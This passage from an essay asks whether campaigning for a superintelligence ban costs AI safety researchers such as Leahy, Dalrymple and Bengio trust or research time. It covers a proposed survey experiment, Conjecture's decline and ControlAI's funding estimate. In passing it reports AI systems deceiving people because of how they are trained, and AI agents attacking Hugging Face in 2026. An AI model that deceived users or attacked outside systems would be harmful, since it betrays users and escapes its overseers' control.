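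Comparing the first two groups would show how much trust he loses by supporting a ban, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of his own project. A fourth group could read about a researcher who leads a rival project but opposes a ban, as LeCun does. The neutral profile would have to avoid the kind of compliment that weakened Thürmer's comparison.

Participants would then say how likely they thought the finding was to be true, what they thought the researcher wanted, and how far they trusted other AI safety researchers. They could also choose whose articles to read, as in Zhang's experiment, because people can easily say they trust someone when they don't. Half of each group should read a reassuring finding instead, such as that the model almost never hid anything. If participants believed a supporter of the ban more when his result undermined his campaign, they would be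 sensibly allowing for his motive and not just rejecting what he said.

The experiment would need many participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, by the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

16 ÷ *d*²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.15, the size Thürmer and colleagues found for ordinary activism, would take about 700 people per group, or 2,100 for the three main groups. The reassuring version would double the total. That is feasible in a survey of the public but much harder with officials. If only 150 officials took part, 50 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 or more, nearly as large as the effect of an arrest on trust in a scientist's expertise. Asking each official to rate several invented researchers would help, although some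 might then guess the experiment's purpose.

A study should include the public, machine-learning researchers and officials, because they might react differently. If officials' trust fell only when the researcher led a rival project, Bengio could keep campaigning and let someone outside LawZero present the evidence for Scientist AI. If backing a ban were enough to lower their trust, governments that want Bengio to chair their assessments would have a good reason to ask him to choose between that role and campaigning.

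## Whether campaigning changed or displaced the research

Campaigning can lead a researcher to do less research, or worse research, even if everyone still trusts him. Briefing lawmakers takes time, and once he has told them that nobody knows how to control advanced AI, he may be reluctant to publish a result that suggests otherwise.

Comparing dates helps test whether campaigning changed or displaced the research, since campaigning cannot have caused a change that came before it. But dates cannot show what Leahy, Dalrymple or Bengio would have achieved if they had stayed out of public debate.

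### Why Conjecture ended

Conjecture had changed its research before Leahy signed the pause letter in March 2023. According to LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, its work had included new ways of thinking about language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the parts of a neural network do). In 2022 the company also ran an incubator for independent researchers, which apparently did not achieve its goals.

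In *Conjecture*, an essay for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote that most of what the company had tried had not worked. The first ideas for cognitive emulation came in late summer 2022, after months of dead ends, and became clearer that winter. The team then needed another year of incremental work before it fully committed to them. Campaigning for a pause therefore cannot explain why Conjecture dropped its earlier projects.

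The year of slow work is harder to judge, because it was also Leahy's first year of campaigning. He talked to British policymakers, appeared on podcasts and spoke at the House of Lords. There he proposed making developers liable for the damage their systems cause and capping the computing power used to train a model, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a third-party digest of his essays and interviews. His anniversary essay lists advising world leaders and appearing on television among the company's achievements, so he evidently saw outreach as part of its work.

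Nobody has published how many hours the campaigning took. Conjecture shrank little, from at least 22 employees in mid-2023 to 20 the following February, but headcount is weak evidence of what people were working on. One reader of the 2023 critique of Conjecture agreed that the company's research was disappointing and suggested three possible reasons: its secrecy, the usual troubles of a start-up, and the difficulty of the problem.

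#### The turn to products

By February 2024 Conjecture was working with its first business customers. Leahy thought safety and sales both required software that does exactly what it is told. He wrote that a cognitive emulation might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but given ten simple tasks it would do all ten in order, every time.

That would have been a real advantage over an ordinary language model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets each task right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of completing all ten is:

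0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

Conjecture was selling reliability while far richer companies were making their own general-purpose models more reliable. A bank might pay a lot to avoid failing one time in ten. But if the next general-purpose model gets each task right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will complete ten tasks in a row about 99 per cent of the time. The bank then has much less reason to buy a special system.

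In 2025 the company changed direction again, towards a product. Leahy announced its end in a retrospective in March 2026. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* cites the retrospective for the view that limited funding and commercial competition can redirect a safety company's research, with the 2025 change as the example. That competition probably included general-purpose models.

According to the same digest, Leahy also wrote that technology had outpaced the institutions that should govern it, and chose policy work as his next step. He had held a similar view for years. In 2025, while Conjecture was changing direction, he was already urging legislators to prevent superintelligence nationally and internationally.

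The most likely explanation is that Conjecture ended when it did for financial reasons, and that Leahy then acted on beliefs he already held. If so, the end of the research freed him to campaign full time. But this relies on Leahy's own account of his reasons, which is second-hand. A founder may find it easier to blame the market than his own divided attention, and the digest cannot show whether Conjecture would have sold more software if Leahy had stayed off television. Conjecture's investors and customers, including those who turned it down, could say more.

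#### What Leahy was willing to admit

Leahy has often said discouraging things about technical research, including that of his own company, Conjecture. In a talk at MIT, which he summarised on LessWrong, he argued that mechanistic interpretability would probably be net dangerous by default, although Conjecture had worked on it. He acknowledged that cognitive emulation did not solve alignment, and that a bounded system could become dangerous if someone removed its limits or ran it in a loop as an open-ended agent.

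These admissions do not hurt his campaign, because a ban looks more necessary when research is going badly. A more revealing test is whether he would say something encouraging about research while asking governments to stop AI development.

Less than a year after signing the pause letter, he wrote of AI safety in the anniversary essay, "We've never been so certain that we have a path forward". An opponent of a pause could have quoted that against him. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, since he was claiming a way to control bounded systems and said in the same essay that nobody had a solution to alignment. Campaigning did not keep him from being optimistic in public, but he was also looking for customers, and optimism helps to sell software. He promised "perfect accuracy" on basic tasks in the essay without giving any test results, and this overselling looks more typical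 of a start-up than of a campaigner.

Leahy's writing shows that campaigning competed with research for some of his time. Before the roadmap of December 2024, he, Alfour and three others wrote *The Compendium*, which sets out their arguments about the race to AGI and how to avoid catastrophe. Leahy and Alfour could have spent that time on cognitive emulation.

After the roadmap, Leahy posted nothing on LessWrong for sixteen months, while Conjecture was turning to products. He returned in April 2026 with an argument against trying to build "safe" superintelligence, followed by a post on the Sanders–Casar bill. If campaign essays had simply replaced research essays, some should have appeared during the gap. Their absence suggests that the business took up his time, but it is only weak evidence because he also publishes elsewhere.

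### ControlAI's price for a ban

ControlAI, Leahy's new employer, claims in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give it "a concrete chance" of achieving an international prohibition on superintelligence within a few years. An earlier version of the title put the chance at 10 per cent, and ControlAI thought $500 million a year would raise it to about 30 per cent.

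Taken literally, and assuming no chance without the money, these figures imply sharply diminishing returns:

- The first $50 million a year buys 10 percentage points, at $5 million each.
- The next $450 million a year buys 20 percentage points, at $22.5 million each.

The probabilities came mostly from gut feeling, according to a footnote. Two authors guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers. One had begun by listing the obstacles to a ban and estimating the chance of overcoming each, but stopped for fear that adding more obstacles would arbitrarily lower the answer.

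This kind of forecast can go wrong when the forecaster divides a task into more obstacles without raising the chance of passing each one. If a ban faces five obstacles and has a 63 per cent chance of passing each one after passing those before it, its overall chance is about 10 per cent. A forecaster who divides the same task into ten smaller obstacles and carelessly gives each of them 63 per cent as well will get about 1 per cent, though the task is no harder. Relying on a gut feeling does not solve this problem, and agreement between two colleagues who believe in the same plan is not independent evidence.

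Readers objected to such a precise percentage in the title of a funding request. One wanted to see whether ControlAI had accurately forecast the costs and results of its earlier programmes. Another replied that forecasting skill does not show that someone can run a nonprofit. ControlAI was right to change the title, since readers could still judge the plan without trusting the percentage.

#### What the estimate leaves out

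A critic of the plan argued that warnings about AI had already backfired, because people who heard that it was dangerous went on to found OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic added that politicians who learn how powerful AI could be might start a military race. A ControlAI author replied that the founders had simply carried on doing what entrepreneurs and AI researchers do. The author thought that democratic decisions involve many more people, which should favour caution once those people understand the risk.

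The reply is plausible, but a donor who accepts the 10 per cent chance of success still needs to know what would happen in the other 90 per cent of cases. If most failures leave the world as it was, the campaign is an attractive bet. If a substantial share of them speed up the race, it could do more harm than good. Campaigners for a ban, like researchers who might accidentally help to build what they fear, risk making the danger worse.

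The estimate is also an imperfect guide to how Leahy ranks campaigning relative to research. It is unconfirmed whether he helped produce it, and it includes no figure for what $50 million would achieve in a laboratory, which a donor would also need to choose between the two.

ControlAI's position is clearer about the order of the work. In explaining it, one author called an enforced global ban a precondition for any plan to build safe superintelligence, and said it was unclear whether ControlAI would eventually look for a safe way to build it. The author added that it would be fine to close the organisation after a victory. This agrees with Leahy's argument that the ban must come first. His move from research to campaigning therefore need not mean that he thinks alignment research is worthless, because he could believe that some of it should wait.

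### Dalrymple's change of role

Dalrymple's programme also changed course in 2025, when AI progress overtook part of its technical plan, and he had no known campaign that could have caused the change. His case makes it more plausible that commercial and technical pressure alone would have been enough to end Conjecture, though it does not prove it.

Dalrymple, who did not campaign, was also open about events having overtaken part of his programme. ARIA had already committed the money, so he could say this and see the funds go to another part of the programme. A company that tells its investors the same thing may lose their funding. With only these cases, nobody can separate the effect of secure funding from the effect of staying out of policy disputes.

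The ordinary explanation for his move to technical advisor is that he had served about a normal ARIA term when Nora Ammann took over as director. It is unconfirmed whether he wanted an extension or the agency offered one. Nothing connects the handover to his warning in the Guardian that January. He stayed with the programme and is not known to have left the director's job to campaign.

It is also unconfirmed whether he changed his mind about how hard alignment is. His reported remarks in November 2025 and January 2026 were about the speed of AI progress, and expecting faster progress is poor evidence of thinking alignment is harder. Someone could decide that alignment is easier than he had feared and still become more worried, if he thought companies would reach dangerous capabilities before anyone had finished the easier work.

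### Bengio's output

Bengio's technical agenda became more developed as his public role grew. If campaigning crowds out research, the effect should have been clearest in his case, because he has taken on two official assessments as well as campaigning since he signed the pause letter. In the same years he co-wrote the papers behind Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI, and between 2025 and 2026 Scientist AI went from an informal proposal to a mathematical argument.

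The subject of his research did change, from making AI more capable to making it safe. Campaigning probably did not cause this, since his alarm at the speed of progress can explain both the change of subject and his decision to sign the letter.

Counting his publications before and after 2023 would not show how much research time he has lost to campaigning. His name can appear on a paper after a year of work or after a few long conversations with the people who did most of the work. He might also have written fewer papers because he was founding LawZero or chairing official assessments, neither of which is campaigning.

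Campaigning could reduce Bengio's own research time and still increase the total research done in his programme. Suppose, using invented figures, that campaigning takes up 20 hours a week he would have spent on research, but attracts enough extra money to employ two researchers for 40 hours each. Scientist AI then gains a net 60 hours a week, but the programme is still worse off if one of his hours is worth more than four of theirs. The real figures would be hard to find, because LawZero would have to know which donations it would have received without his campaigning.

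### Bengio's two messages in 2026

In January 2026 Bengio was much more optimistic because of his new research, but by November he was warning that things could go wrong sooner than he had thought. A suspicious listener might conclude that he expresses whichever outlook suits the occasion.

The statements need not conflict, since someone can become more hopeful about a solution while the problem gets worse. In January he was talking about what researchers could build, and the later warning was about what companies were building.

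An invented example shows how the two changes could cancel out. Suppose that in 2025 Bengio thought Scientist AI had a 20 per cent chance of working and, if it worked, a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time. His research then raises the chance that it works to 50 per cent, but events over the summer cut the chance that it arrives in time to 20 per cent:

| | Chance that it works | Chance that it arrives in time if it works | Chance of both |
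|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| After | 50% | 20% | 10% |

He would have good reason to sound much more hopeful about the science and much more worried about the companies, even though his estimate of the overall chance had not changed.

He made his January forecast before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which raised the risk. Without such an event, there would be a conflict if he had meant in January that the total risk had fallen a great deal. A scientist who repeated the same forecast after the attack would need to explain why the attack gave him no reason to revise it.

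Only three months after he signed the call for a ban, Bengio told a business magazine that the technical outlook had improved, a remark that an opponent of the ban could have used. This is some evidence against the charge that campaigning makes him hide good news, but it is weaker than it looks because the good news was about his own remedy.

Bengio's explanation of why AI systems deceive people, which blames the way companies train them, offers a better test because someone could accept or reject it whatever they thought of regulation or a ban. If it is right, a model trained differently should deceive people less, and LawZero can check whether it does. A negative result would weaken LawZero's case for Scientist AI, even if it strengthened the case for a ban. A positive result would weaken the case for a ban by suggesting that companies could fix one of the dangers without stopping.

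If LawZero publishes its planned experiments beforehand, with the results it expects, outsiders will be able to see whether any of them go missing.
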